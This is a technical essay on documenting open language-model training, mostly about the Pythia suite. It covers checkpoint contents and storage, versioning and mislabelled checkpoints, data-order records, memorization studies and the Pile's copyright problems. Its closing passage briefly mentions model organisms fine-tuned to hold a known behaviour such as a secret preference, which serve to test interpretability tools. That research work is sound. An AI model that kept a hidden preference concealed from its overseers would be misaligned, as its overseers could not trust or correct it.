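| Part | What it holds | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself, usually in a 16-bit format | There is no model to study |
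| Master weights | A 32-bit copy, which the optimizer updates | Training restarts from rounded numbers |
| Optimizer state | Two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares | The first updates after the restart have the wrong size and direction |
| Schedule position | The step count, the learning rate and, in fp16, the current loss scale | The learning rate jumps, perhaps back to the start of the warm-up |
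| Random-number state | How far each generator has got through its list | Dropout and any later shuffling differ |
| Place in the data | The next batch to read | The model repeats or skips text |

Training needs the 32-bit copy because late updates can be too small to change an fp16 weight. Near 0.02, neighbouring fp16 values are about 0.000015 apart, so adding 0.000005 to a weight of 0.02 has no effect, however many times it is repeated. In the 32-bit copy, three such additions add up to a full fp16 step. By the end of training, the 12B model's learning rate is 0.000012, and Adam, the optimizer EleutherAI used, usually changes each weight by about that much or less per update.

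An odd case in PolyPythias illustrates how the optimizer state affects training. Tang and colleagues examined the three 160M runs that were supposed to differ from the default model only in their initial weights. The weights differed at step 0 but matched the default model's exactly at step 1, so something had apparently reset them. With the same weights and data, the next update should have been nearly the same, but its cosine similarity to the default model's was only 0.67. Tang and colleagues suggest that the software computed the first gradient using the old weights, then reset the weights but kept the optimizer's averages. This is plausible because, with Adam's usual settings, the first gradient still makes up about 47% of the averaged gradient at the second step.

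They also checked that the finished models descend from the reset weights. A few rows of weights belong to padding tokens that never occur in the text, so training shrinks these rows but doesn't change their direction. In the finished models, the rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1. Researchers can use the same comparison to check whether other checkpoints share an initialization. The three runs here are labeled "only parameters", but they share an initialization, so researchers can't use them to study the effect of different initial weights.

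A complete checkpoint can also fail to load correctly. Lightrun's *Checkpoint loading not working correctly*, a repost of a bug report, describes such a problem in GPT-NeoX. The model's loss was about 4 at the time of saving and 8 after reloading, as if training had started over.

Developers can catch such faults with a test replay. They save the training state at some step, let the run take two more steps and save again. Then they load the first state in a new process, repeat the two steps and compare the results. If the loss on the first batch differs, the weights or the position in the data are wrong. If the loss matches but the updated weights don't, the fault is probably in the optimizer state or the learning rate. The second step checks that the data and the schedule advance correctly. On the same machines with deterministic operations, everything should match exactly.

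According to its documentation, EleutherAI provides optimizer states only for the final step, and researchers can email to request others. The README copied by Ecosyste.ms attributes this to file size and low expected demand. Pythia Paths reports that the repositories in GPT-NeoX's own format now hold many more optimizer states. The ones it sampled include the schedule position and the random-number state, but it cautions that exact continuation is unproven until someone replays a step. Starting from step 0 is easier because the optimizer's averages are still empty and the data starts from the beginning, which is why *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* could begin there.

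### How to space checkpoints

Pythia has 11 checkpoints up to step 512 and another 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. In the first set, the amount of training doubles from each checkpoint to the next. In the second, the proportional increase shrinks from a doubling between steps 1,000 and 2,000 to 0.7% between steps 142,000 and 143,000. The 1-back heads and the heads for ambiguous words both develop at around steps 1,000 to 2,000, where the checkpoints are still a doubling apart.

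The later checkpoints are useful for questions that need equal gaps. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used 96 evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints, so each interval contained the same amount of new text. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* tested whether recent changes in the weights predict the next ones, which also works best with equal intervals. A few widely spread checkpoints can be enough to study the whole of training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) used only 19 of the 1.4B model's 154 checkpoints, each usually between 1.3 and 2 times as far into training as the one before.

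Several other suites save their first checkpoints too late for studying circuits that form early in training. *Learning to Read Out* reviewed the options for a study that needed checkpoints around step 1,000. The 1-back heads in Pythia had formed after about 2 billion tokens, but TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart, or about 94 billion tokens.

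### What early checkpoints reveal and what the gaps hide

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia's checkpoints to track the circuits for several tasks during training. Models of different sizes gained abilities after similar numbers of tokens. The attention heads that performed a given function sometimes changed, but the circuit's overall method stayed the same.

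*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) looks more closely at early training and reports a stage where accuracy on one of these tasks falls below chance. The model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the café, Tom gave a coffee to" and should continue with "Anna". Dahiya and Blondin counted how often it preferred the right name to the repeated one, so guessing would score 50%. The 160M model started near 50%, fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later rose to almost 100%. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from step 1,000 to step 10,000, so the loss curve does not show the dip.

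To find the cause, they replaced the output of selected heads with an average taken from prompts without a repeated name. This strengthened the model's preference for the right name, so these heads had been weakening it. When they changed the name at the position the heads were reading from, the heads' output followed the new name, which is good evidence that they copy names. In the finished 160M model, another head lowers the score of the repeated name, but at step 2,000 that head gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. Putting its finished weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the later improvement across three model sizes.

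A researcher with only the finished model would find the suppressing head but wouldn't learn that the copying heads had once led the model to the wrong answer. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine PolyPythias runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested, so the dip isn't specific to one run.

The released checkpoints are too far apart to date the dip precisely. The lowest score comes at step 2,000 in the 160M and 410M models and at step 1,000 in the 1B model. But the true low point could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000 for the 160M model and between steps 512 and 2,000 for the 1B model. These ranges overlap, so the data don't show that the 1B model reached its low point first.

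Dahiya and Blondin therefore trained a 160M model themselves (*pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, 2026). They saved it every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 up to step 10,000, which gave them 104 checkpoints from the first 7% of a normal Pythia run. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. This figure can't simply fill the gap for the official model, because the new run had a different seed and its loss at step 1,000 differed from the official deduplicated model's by 0.287. From step 2,000 on, the two losses stayed within 0.056 of each other.

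Researchers can also create gaps by testing only some of the available checkpoints. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether pushing a model's activations in a particular direction changed its answers, using six Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints each. Of the 48 combinations, only the 12B model at step 8,000 showed a clear positive effect, scoring 2.49 standard deviations above random pushes. The effect was absent at steps 4,000 and 16,000. Xun makes no claim about its timing and says it may be noise. That caution seems wise, because chance alone would produce about one score above 2 in 48 tests. EleutherAI released checkpoints for every thousand steps between 4,000 and 16,000, so anyone can run the missing tests. Testing between steps 1,000 and 2,000 would require more training, because there are no released checkpoints in that interval.

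### Storage, and what to keep

EleutherAI's model card for *Pythia-70M* also covers the rest of the suite, and gives the 12B model's exact size as 11,846,072,320 parameters. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes and a 32-bit number takes 4, so the master copy and Adam's two averages, all stored in 32 bits, add 12 bytes per parameter.

| What the developer saves | Bytes per parameter | One checkpoint | All 154 |
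|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 23.7 GB | 3.65 TB |
| Master weights and Adam's averages | 12 | 142 GB | 21.9 TB |
| Both | 14 | 166 GB | 25.5 TB |

The optimizer files make a full checkpoint seven times as large as the weights alone, and few people download them, so it's understandable that EleutherAI didn't offer them for every step. The rest of the training state takes up very little space.

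A reasonable compromise is to save the weights at every scheduled step and the full training state less often. Saving full states every 10,000 steps, plus one at the end, would add 15 × 142 GB, or about 2.1 TB. Anyone who needed the full state at another step could load the previous one and train forward. Based on Pythia's total training time, the 12B model takes about 506 A100-hours per 1,000 steps, so the longest replay would take about 5,000 A100-hours. A developer who expects many experiments to need replays should save full states more often.

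For small models, there is little reason to limit checkpoint storage. A full checkpoint of the 160M model takes about 2.3 GB, and all 154 take 350 GB, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

Early training warrants a larger share of the checkpoints than it had in Pythia. Saving weights every 50 steps between 512 and 3,000 would add 47 checkpoints, which take up about 1.1 TB for the 12B model and 15 GB for the 160M model. Dropping every second checkpoint after step 51,000 would free nearly as much space and leave the remaining late checkpoints evenly spaced. It also makes sense to save the full training state just before any planned change, such as a new data mixture or a learning-rate cooldown, since researchers will want to know what would have happened without the change.

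### Step numbers and token counts

Pythia's checkpoint labels give only the training step, and in the first release some labels did not match the actual step. EleutherAI trained the original 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, now marked "v0", for 71,500 steps with batches of about 4 million tokens, while the other sizes used batches of 2 million. It saved the three models every 500 steps but doubled the step numbers in their labels, so that "step1000" would correspond to the same amount of training text for every size. According to the README copied by Ecosyste.ms, "step1000" of the 1.4B v0 model is therefore the model after 500 steps.

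These step labels make it easier to compare models by amount of text, but they mislead anyone who counts updates or works out the learning rate from the step number. EleutherAI explains the labels in the README and fixed the problem in the current suite by retraining the models with equal batch sizes. But the v0 models are still online, and someone who sees only the branch name has no reason to suspect a problem.

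A name that gives both the step and the token count avoids the problem. The 1.4B v0 checkpoint could be "step500-tokens2.1B", and its counterpart in another size "step1000-tokens2.1B". Ai2 names OLMo checkpoints this way. One branch of OLMo 2 1B is named "stage1-step140000-tokens294B", which also identifies the training stage. The token count restarts from zero in the second stage, so it isn't the total the model has seen. A full record should give both the tokens in the current stage and the total.

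LLM360 numbered Amber's checkpoints from 000 to 359, so users need another document to tell how much training each one had. EleutherAI has moved partway towards OLMo's practice. The card for its *pythia 160m seed1* has a table that lists token counts beside the step labels, though the labels haven't changed.

### Why "main" is not enough

Hugging Face hosts Pythia and stores each model in a Git repository, which tracks versions of files. EleutherAI put each checkpoint on its own branch, such as "step3000". A user who doesn't name a branch gets "main".

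| Identifier | What it identifies | Can it change? | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | The latest version of one line of files | Yes, with any upload | Which files someone downloaded last year |
| Tag | One version that the owner has marked | The owner can delete it and reuse the name | Whether that has happened |
| Commit hash | Every file in the repository at one moment | No | Which file the user's software loaded |
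| Content hash | The exact bytes of one file | No | Where the file came from |
| DOI (a permanent identifier for citations) | A published item, such as a repository | The DOI stays the same, but the page can change | Which of the repository's checkpoints someone used |
| Cryptographic signature | The holder of a private key, who vouched for certain files | Any change to the files makes it invalid | Whether the files have the right label |

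According to EleutherAI's model card, "step143000" corresponds exactly to "main". Pythia Paths checked this for the deduplicated 70M model and found that the two names lead to different commits. The PyTorch files in the two commits had the same content hash, but the newer safetensors files did not. The weights may still be the same, since a safetensors file also contains a header, and a different header changes the hash. A user can't learn about these differences from the card, and EleutherAI can change "main" again at any time.

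The model stored in a repository can also be replaced with a different one. The repository "pythia-14m" held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026, and now holds one trained on the standard Pile. Pythia Paths could trace an archived evaluation of the earlier model to the deduplicated version because the evaluation recorded a commit hash. But the 27 evaluation files it examined for the deduplicated 70M model record only branch names. If EleutherAI replaces those weights, readers won't be able to tell which version the scores describe.

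Dahiya and Blondin's retrained model has a DOI, which makes it easy to cite, but one DOI covers the whole repository, so a paper also has to state the revision. A developer can also sign a release, usually by listing the content hashes of all its files and signing the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that nobody has altered the files. A signature doesn't protect against the developer's own mistakes, which have caused most of Pythia's known problems.

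### Missing, identical and mislabelled checkpoints

Missing files are the easiest fault to notice, because the download fails. In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, a Hugging Face discussion, users reported that weights were missing from ten 12B checkpoints and from the 1B checkpoint at step 116,000. Nine models also had no "step143000" branch. A maintainer uploaded the 12B files and promised the 1B one after a delay caused by Hugging Face's upload limits, but did not explain why the files had been missing.

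The issue list at Ecosyste.ms includes an earlier report that the 12B model was missing checkpoints for steps 4,000 and 32,000, and another report of a possible error in the deduplicated 12B model at step 32,000. Both issues are closed, and EleutherAI's *pythia-12b* page now shows weights for step 4,000.

The identical weights at steps 0 and 1 are probably a harmless result of a learning rate that started at exactly zero. Loss scaling is a less likely cause, because the standard 1B model, which EleutherAI trained in bf16, shows the same thing. The three reset 160M runs also support the learning rate explanation. If the first update had been discarded, the optimizer's averages would have stayed empty, and the next update would have closely matched the default model's. If this explanation is right, the "step512" checkpoint has had at most 511 effective updates.

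Identical weights in the 2.8B model were a real fault that took years to explain. In 2024, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* left the 2.8B model out of its results because the model's checkpoints didn't seem to match the data order. In 2026, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* compared five generations of 2.8B repositories and found that the standard version was corrupt in the latest three. In the current generation, each branch held several versions of the weights. The single-file versions were the same at every step, while the version split across several files was a copy of the *deduplicated* model at that step. Two researchers could therefore request the same commit and study different weights, depending on which version their software loaded.

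Both kinds of copy can ruin a study of training without causing an error message. With the single file, the model appears never to learn anything. With the split files, the curve looks normal but belongs to the other model, so a comparison between the standard and deduplicated versions would find no difference. Xun's project caught the fault because it required every checkpoint of a model to have a different content hash. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) excluded its 2.8B checkpoints from steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 after finding that they all loaded the same weights, as the single-file fault would cause.

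EleutherAI was repairing the files when the comparison of the five generations came out. Xun completed the 2.8B measurements with a commit that passed the check, so at least one sound copy was available.

Another problem with this model is that it was probably trained on the wrong dataset. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model's predictions reflect the order of a particular set of training data. The predictions of the model labelled "2.8b-deduped" showed no link to the deduplicated order (p = 0.91) but a very strong one to the standard order (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰). Checking hashes for duplicate files couldn't have revealed this, because the model's files differ from step to step as they should.

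### How to pin and check a file

A researcher can do most of the following with a short script.

1. **Find the commit.** The "Files and versions" page shows the latest commit on each branch. It displays a short form, such as "c5fa278" for the 12B model at step 4,000. Record the full 40 characters.
2. **Download by commit.** Put the full hash in the "revision" setting, where most example code has a branch name. Later uploads to the branch will then have no effect on the study.
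3. **Check the file.** Compute the SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of 64 characters, for each weight file and compare it with the one on Hugging Face. A mismatch means that the download is damaged or is a different version.
4. **Compare the hashes across the series.** Every checkpoint should be different, except for steps 0 and 1 in Pythia. Compare them with the hashes of related models too, because the copied 2.8B files differed from step to step.
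5. **Record which file the software loaded.** If a branch contains several formats, choose one explicitly. To find out whether two formats hold the same weights, load both and compare the numbers, since their file hashes will differ anyway.
6. **Measure the loss on a fixed piece of text at every checkpoint.** A flat stretch early in training suggests copies, and a single point far from its neighbours suggests a file from another run.

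The third step can't detect a file that was already wrong when the developer uploaded it, because Hugging Face computes its hash from the same wrong file. Developers should therefore hash each checkpoint on the training cluster right after saving it, and publish the hashes. If they convert the weights to another format for release, they should also load the converted file and compare its weights with the originals. EleutherAI's README already gives a SHA-256 hash for the deduplicated training data, and similar hashes for the checkpoints would have let the first person to download the 2.8B model discover the fault.

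## Recording what data the model saw and in what order

Researchers can use a hash to confirm which weights are in Pythia's "step3000" checkpoint, but the hash doesn't identify the text the model was trained on. Without a record of that text, researchers can't tell whether the model is working out an answer or repeating one from its training data.

### Four records

Developers need four separate records of their data, and they can keep some of them while losing others.

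| Record | What it contains | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where each document came from, when, and under what licence | Does this feature respond to code, or to anything from GitHub? |
| Filtering | The rules for removing documents, their thresholds and what they removed | Did the model read this sentence once or hundreds of times? |
| Packing | The tokenizer, how documents were joined, and the length of each sequence | Does this attention head look for the start of a document? |
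| Batch | Which sequences the model read at each step | What had the model just read when this circuit formed? |

A study of how a finished model adds two numbers may need none of these records, but most studies of training need several.

Knowing where the training text came from helps explain changes in loss. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that text from GitHub and ArXiv has a lower average loss than text from Wikipedia or general web pages. If the loss falls at one step, the batch may have contained more code. But source labels are easy to lose. In Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests*, two users ask for a version of the deduplicated Pile that includes them.

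The filtering record shows what "deduplicated" means. EleutherAI cut the Pile from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion using MinHash, a quick way to estimate how much two documents overlap, with a threshold of 0.87. But two documents with an estimated similarity of 0.8 would both have stayed, and a famous quotation can still occur in thousands of otherwise different documents. Developers who train on several amounts of data should also record how the subsets relate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used datasets in which each larger one included the smaller ones, so comparing them tests the effect of adding text.

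Token counts depend on the tokenizer and on any cleaning of the text. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) gives 371 billion tokens for its copy of the Pile, 11% more than EleutherAI's count. A different tokenizer probably explains most of the gap, though the developers had also repaired corrupted characters before counting.

Pythia's developers packed documents by joining them end to end and cutting the result into sequences of equal length. One sequence might contain the end of a recipe and the start of a court judgment, and unless the software prevents it, the model can use the recipe when predicting the judgment. The Beam team put a marker at the end of each document, restarted the position numbers and blocked attention between documents. An attention head that looks for the start of a document could develop quite differently under these two methods. Packing can also affect small experiments. *Stress-testing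 Alignment Midtraining* (2026) turned packing off for one fine-tuning stage because it changes which examples the model processes together.

The batch record needs more than a seed. In a data-loading library from MosaicML, the order also depends on settings such as the shuffling method, the size of the blocks it shuffles, the batch size on each device and a node count. The safest record is a list of the sequences the loader delivered. Without it, the order can be hard to reconstruct even for an open dataset. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* thanks two people for help reconstructing OLMo's training data.

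### From a step number to the text

Each Pythia step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so

tokens seen = step × 2,097,152.

| Checkpoint | Tokens seen | Place in the deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 3% of the way through the first pass |
| Step 98,000 | 205.5 billion | Last checkpoint before the text repeats |
| Step 99,000 | 207.6 billion | First checkpoint after the text starts to repeat |
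| Step 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 45% of the way through the second pass |

Dividing 207 billion by 2,097,152 puts the start of the second pass near step 98,700. The 207 billion is rounded, so the true step could be about 240 earlier or later, but it still falls between the same two checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues suggested comparing these checkpoints to study repetition, and found no evidence that the second pass lowered benchmark scores. The calculation assumes that the software finished the first pass before starting the second. If it shuffled both passes together, repeated documents would occur throughout training.

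The standard Pile has the opposite problem. Training on it stopped after 299.9 billion of its 334 billion tokens, so about 10% of it went unused. Finding a document in the Pile therefore doesn't prove that a standard Pythia model was trained on it. The unused part could be a good control group for memorization studies, because it comes from the same sources as the rest.

### The released files and the batch viewer

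EleutherAI released the training data as token numbers, both unshuffled and already in training order. The unshuffled deduplicated data comes in 83 pieces. According to the README copied by Ecosyste.ms, preparing it takes over a day. The README gives a SHA-256 hash, beginning 0cd548ef, for checking the joined file. It also recommends downloading this file instead of tokenizing the Pile again, which might change the order. The hash shows that a copy matches EleutherAI's file, but not that a given model trained on it. (The 2.8B model labelled "deduped" probably didn't.)

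The preshuffled files are easier to use. The standard version, EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, comes in pieces of up to 30 GB and should take up about 600 GB in total, since the run used 146,432,000 sequences of 2,049 tokens at two bytes per token.

EleutherAI's batch viewer script extracts the data for a chosen range of steps and saves it as a table of token numbers, with one row per sequence. To see what a model read between its checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000, a researcher would set the start to 2,000 and the end to 3,000, because the count begins at zero. This is worth checking on a small range first, since someone has proposed a correction to the documentation's description of the indexing.

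The Hugging Face user pietrolesci has repackaged the deduplicated data into 143 ordinary table files. Each file holds 1,000 batches, the amount of text Pythia trained on between consecutive later checkpoints, and each sequence is labeled with its batch number. Most researchers should probably start with this version.

Whichever version they use, researchers can check that the data match the model by comparing a checkpoint's loss on batches from just before it was saved with its loss on batches from just after. The loss should be slightly lower on the earlier batches, which the model has just trained on. If a large sample shows no difference, the data or the checkpoint may be mislabeled.

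### Problems that users found

We know about gaps in Pythia's data record mostly from users who tried to use it. The outcomes below come from the issue list, the README and later releases.

| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Why do sequences have 2,049 tokens? | EleutherAI answered it, and the README now explains it |
| Where are the end-of-document tokens? | Still open when Ecosyste.ms listed it, and the README contradicts the data |
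| Has the data been shuffled? | The README now links to preshuffled files, but the issue was still open |
| Which sequences does the second pass repeat? | Still open, with three comments |
| Can EleutherAI release the shuffled index files? | It later did, for ten seeds |

Each sequence includes an extra token because the model reads tokens 1 to 2,048 and predicts tokens 2 to 2,049. A program that cuts the preshuffled data every 2,048 tokens will drift by one token per sequence. After two batches it will be off by a full sequence, without any error message.

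#### Missing end-of-document tokens

According to the README, a special token with the number 0 separates documents. But markschoene reported in *No EOD Tokens in EleutherAI/pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled* that the smallest token number in the preshuffled data is 2, after checking with the batch viewer and recording the tokens that reached a model during training. pietrolesci had already noticed the same thing in a small sample, in the Hugging Face discussion *Sequence "packing" logic*. A March 2025 copy of the README still described the separators.

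Either Pythia trained without separators, or EleutherAI lost them when it prepared the files for release. A researcher should be able to tell which by comparing the direction of token 0's row in the input embedding matrix at step 1 and step 143,000, as with the padding tokens that Tang and colleagues examined. If the direction is the same, the model never trained on that token.

Many interpretability researchers start every prompt with an end-of-text token, a habit that comes from GPT-2. If Pythia never trained on this token, the token's embedding is still random and the model never learned to handle it. Until someone establishes whether Pythia saw the token in training, it would be sensible to run important experiments with and without it.

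#### Unclear shuffling

GPT-NeoX can shuffle the packed sequences as well as the documents. According to *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, the preshuffled data is one continuous stream with no document boundaries, so document-level shuffling has no effect.

The author also retrained the 70M model on three arrangements of the deduplicated data. At step 128, the cosine similarity to EleutherAI's checkpoint was 0.999869 for preshuffled data with its sequences shuffled again, 0.999866 for the same data without further shuffling, and 0.999771 for the original data with both kinds of shuffling. The first two runs read different batches but matched almost equally well, so the comparison is too insensitive at this stage to show which order EleutherAI used.

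The index files that EleutherAI later released should be better evidence. For each of ten seeds, they record the order of the documents, where each sequence begins and the order of the sequences. All ten sets take up only 32.1 GB. The file names in *pile preshuffled seeds* give 147,164,160 sequences, enough for 143,715 steps. That is exactly 0.5% more than the run used, presumably as a safety margin.

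However, the instructions conflict. The card for those index files tells users to download the preshuffled Pile, while EleutherAI's card for the 160M seed 1 model tells them to tokenize the Pile themselves. The same index would select different text from each dataset. A researcher should run the loss check on both datasets before relying on either.

### Changing the pronouns

Biderman and colleagues needed a good batch record for their pronoun experiment, in which they repeated the end of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They restarted the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models at about step 133,000, and also restarted the 1.4B model at about step 113,000.

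They used two tests of gender bias. WinoBias measures whether a model links occupations to pronouns in stereotypical ways, and CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities the model gives to more and less stereotypical sentences. Stereotypical answers on WinoBias became less common at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from mostly stereotypical answers to mostly anti-stereotypical ones. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Performance on LAMBADA, a general test of predicting the last word of a passage, hardly changed.

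This is strong evidence that pronouns late in training affect these scores. It is weaker evidence about how the original bias arose:

- The team replaced masculine pronouns instead of balancing the two, so the models read text with almost no "he" in it. That may be why the 6.9B model overshot.
- By the calculation above, both restarts fall in the second pass through the data. The models had probably read most of the altered documents once already, with the original pronouns. The experiment therefore tests whether new text can override an old association, which is different from never learning it.
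- The changes came at the end of training, and the same change in the first 7% might have faded.
- The developers of both tests designed them for other kinds of model, so the team had to adapt them. CrowS-Pairs scores also jumped around during training, and the team couldn't tell whether the bias or the test was unstable.

Pythia Paths reports that EleutherAI has released the altered 70M model, so a researcher could examine its internals to find what changed without repeating the training.

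### Does the model memorize later text more?

Some of Pythia's developers expected models to memorize text best when they see it late in training, because they have had less time to integrate it with the rest of what they have learned. If so, a developer could protect private text by putting it early in the training data.

To test this, *Pythia* gave the model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The team then counted the memorized sequences in each group of 512, in training order.

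If position makes no difference, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a constant rate. With an average of λ per group, the probability of finding exactly k memorized sequences is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The counts fitted this distribution very well, and the team concluded that training order has little effect on memorization. They still advised developers to put any sensitive text at the start of training, so that developers can find out early whether the model is memorizing it.

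The counts can fit well even if there is a modest trend. Suppose the average is five per group, but the rate rises steadily from 10% below average at the start of training to 10% above it at the end. The variance of the counts would be only about 1.7% higher than with a constant rate, which would be hard to see in a plot. Plotting the counts against the training step would test for a trend more directly.

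*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* came to a different conclusion using Pythia's data order. Lesci and colleagues defined memorization as the effect of training on a piece of text on the model's ability to predict that text. They couldn't observe what the same model would have done without the text, so they borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

memorization = (change in score on the trained batch) − (change in score on unseen text).

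The score is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts the text better. Suppose the score on a batch rises from −2.50 just before training on it to −2.30 at a later checkpoint, while the score on unseen text rises from −2.50 to −2.45. General improvement accounts for 0.05 of the batch's 0.20 rise, and memorization accounts for the remaining 0.15.

By this measure, the position of the text in training and the learning rate considerably affected memorization. Larger models memorized more strongly and for longer, and the pattern was similar enough across sizes to predict memorization in large models from small ones.

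Both results can be true, because training on a batch can make it slightly easier to predict without making the model reproduce any of it word for word. Exact reproduction is rare and may depend more on how often a passage occurs than on when the model was last trained on it. The second study gives reason to doubt the first one's answer about whether private text is safer early in training, but the first is more relevant to a developer worried about word-for-word leaks.

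The difference-in-differences method assumes that, without training on the batch, the model's score on it would have changed at the same rate as its score on unseen text. It also assumes that training on the batch had no effect before it happened. The second assumption would fail for batches from the second pass, because the model had already been trained on those documents. The method also gives an average for a batch, so it can't show that the model memorized a particular document.

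### Datasheets and machine-readable records

A datasheet answers standard questions about a dataset, such as why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. It is a good place to record the sources and explain the filtering, but each processed version of the data needs its own record. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao wrote the Pile's datasheet in 2022, before Pythia came out, so it doesn't cover how EleutherAI later deduplicated and packed the data for that suite.

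Software can't easily check a datasheet, because it is ordinary prose. Croissant, a format that the industry group MLCommons introduced in 2024, describes a dataset in a structured file that programs can read. The file can list the dataset's files with their hashes and define what each column contains. For pietrolesci's version of the Pythia data, it could define the columns for batch numbers and token IDs so that standard tools could load them correctly.

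Croissant describes datasets, but the batch record is specific to a training run. Ten PolyPythias runs with different seeds can train on the same dataset in ten different orders. A developer should therefore publish a Croissant file for the dataset and, for each run, a separate batch index that includes the dataset's hash.

None of this guarantees that the description is true. A Croissant file could include the README's statement that token 0 separates documents even if that statement were wrong. The developer should add a short test that counts the separators, decodes a few known sequences and checks them against the originals.

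### Tracing an answer back to the data

OlmoTrace, Ai2's tracing tool, searches the training data of OLMo models for passages that occur word for word in a model's answer, and shows the user where the matches came from. It favours long and unusual matches, because a phrase like "on the other hand" occurs in a great many documents.

A word-for-word match between a model's output and its training data shows that the passage is in the dataset, but not that the model used that document. The model might have learned the fact from many paraphrases or composed the sentence itself. The absence of a match shows even less, because a model can learn a fact from a French document and state it in English, which a word-for-word search would miss.

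Researchers can also count matches in the training data. Biderman and colleagues counted how often the numbers in their multiplication tests and the names in trivia questions appeared in the data up to each checkpoint. In the larger models, the link between frequency and accuracy emerged only after step 65,000. This link is still a correlation, and common numbers may also be easier to multiply, for example because more of them are small or round.

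To show that a passage caused an answer, a researcher has to change the passage and train again. They can use the batch record to find where to start. If a passage occurs only at step 120,500, they can restore the training state from step 120,000, replace the passage and continue. Comparing the released checkpoints on either side is much less informative, because the model was trained on 1,024,000 sequences between them. In most cases, OlmoTrace is best for choosing which passage to test.

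### Data that developers can't share

The Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied without permission. A group that had hosted the collection removed it in 2023 after a complaint from Danish rights holders. Authors also sued companies that had used it to train models. In 2025, US judges in separate cases against Anthropic and Meta held that training on books could be fair use, but the judge in Anthropic's case held that fair use did not cover keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Those rulings came from trial courts and concerned companies' use of the books, so they offer little assurance that a research group can legally distribute copies.

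The Pile's original page is no longer much use for downloading it. EleutherAI's *pile* repository on Hugging Face contains a description and a loading script but no data, and the script no longer works with current versions of Hugging Face's "datasets" library, according to Oumi, an open-source training toolkit.

EleutherAI's 2026 instructions for the index files still direct users to the preshuffled token files. Tokenizing doesn't remove the copyright problem, because anyone with the tokenizer can turn the tokens back into text. A laboratory that depends on these files should therefore prepare in case they disappear, and get legal advice before publishing its own copy.

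#### Openly licensed replacements

Developers of a new reference model can avoid much of this trouble by training it on data they are allowed to share. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* introduces 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, which EleutherAI and its partners spent two years collecting. They trained two models on it, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, for one trillion and two trillion tokens.

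Training new suites on the Common Pile makes it much more likely that the full data record will still be available in ten years, which seems worth a moderate loss in performance. Some legal risk remains, because someone may have put an open licence on text they didn't own, and a licence can require users to credit the author. Studies of Pythia still need the Pile, because that is the dataset Pythia was trained on.

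#### Partial substitutes

When developers can't share the text, they can still publish parts of the record:

- **Hashes.** A hash for each document lets someone who already has a copy confirm that it is the right one. A single hash for the whole dataset is much less useful, since removing one book changes it and nobody can tell which other documents still match.
- **Document indices.** An index lists document numbers and their order without the text. Pythia's index files take up about 3.2 GB per seed, compared with about 600 GB for the tokens. *finepdfs edu 32*, a small tokenized dataset, has a file that links every document to its number in the original collection, partly so that its maintainer can honour requests for removal.
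- **Rebuild scripts.** A script can download documents from their original sources and process them again. Web pages change or disappear, however, so the result will drift away from the original. The hashes show how far.

These substitutes work best together. With an index, hashes and a legal copy of most of the documents, a researcher could reconstruct most of the batches and identify the incomplete ones. They could then count how often a word occurs in the surviving text, but could not retrain the model exactly.

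Developers should also be careful about how they remove a document. If they delete a book of 100,000 tokens before packing, every later document starts 100,000 tokens earlier, and almost every later sequence changes. Overwriting the book with 100,000 copies of a placeholder token keeps all the other text in place. In a shuffled dataset like Pythia's, the book would be spread over about 50 sequences, and developers would need the index to find them.

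## Documenting models built to contain a known behaviour or mechanism

Interpretability tools are hard to test on ordinary models because even a complete record of the training data doesn't show what a model learned from it. If a tool indicates that an attention head copies names, or that a chat model has a secret preference, there is no known answer to check that result against. Researchers therefore build models for which they already know the answer. They can choose the mechanism a model uses, so that they know how it computes its output. They can also fine-tune a behaviour into an existing model, so that they know what they trained it to do but not how it does it, and many AI safety researchers use "model organism" to mean this second kind.

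### Fixing the mechanism

Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. The researcher writes the program in RASP, a language designed around the operations a transformer can perform, so each step ends up in a known attention head or feedforward layer.

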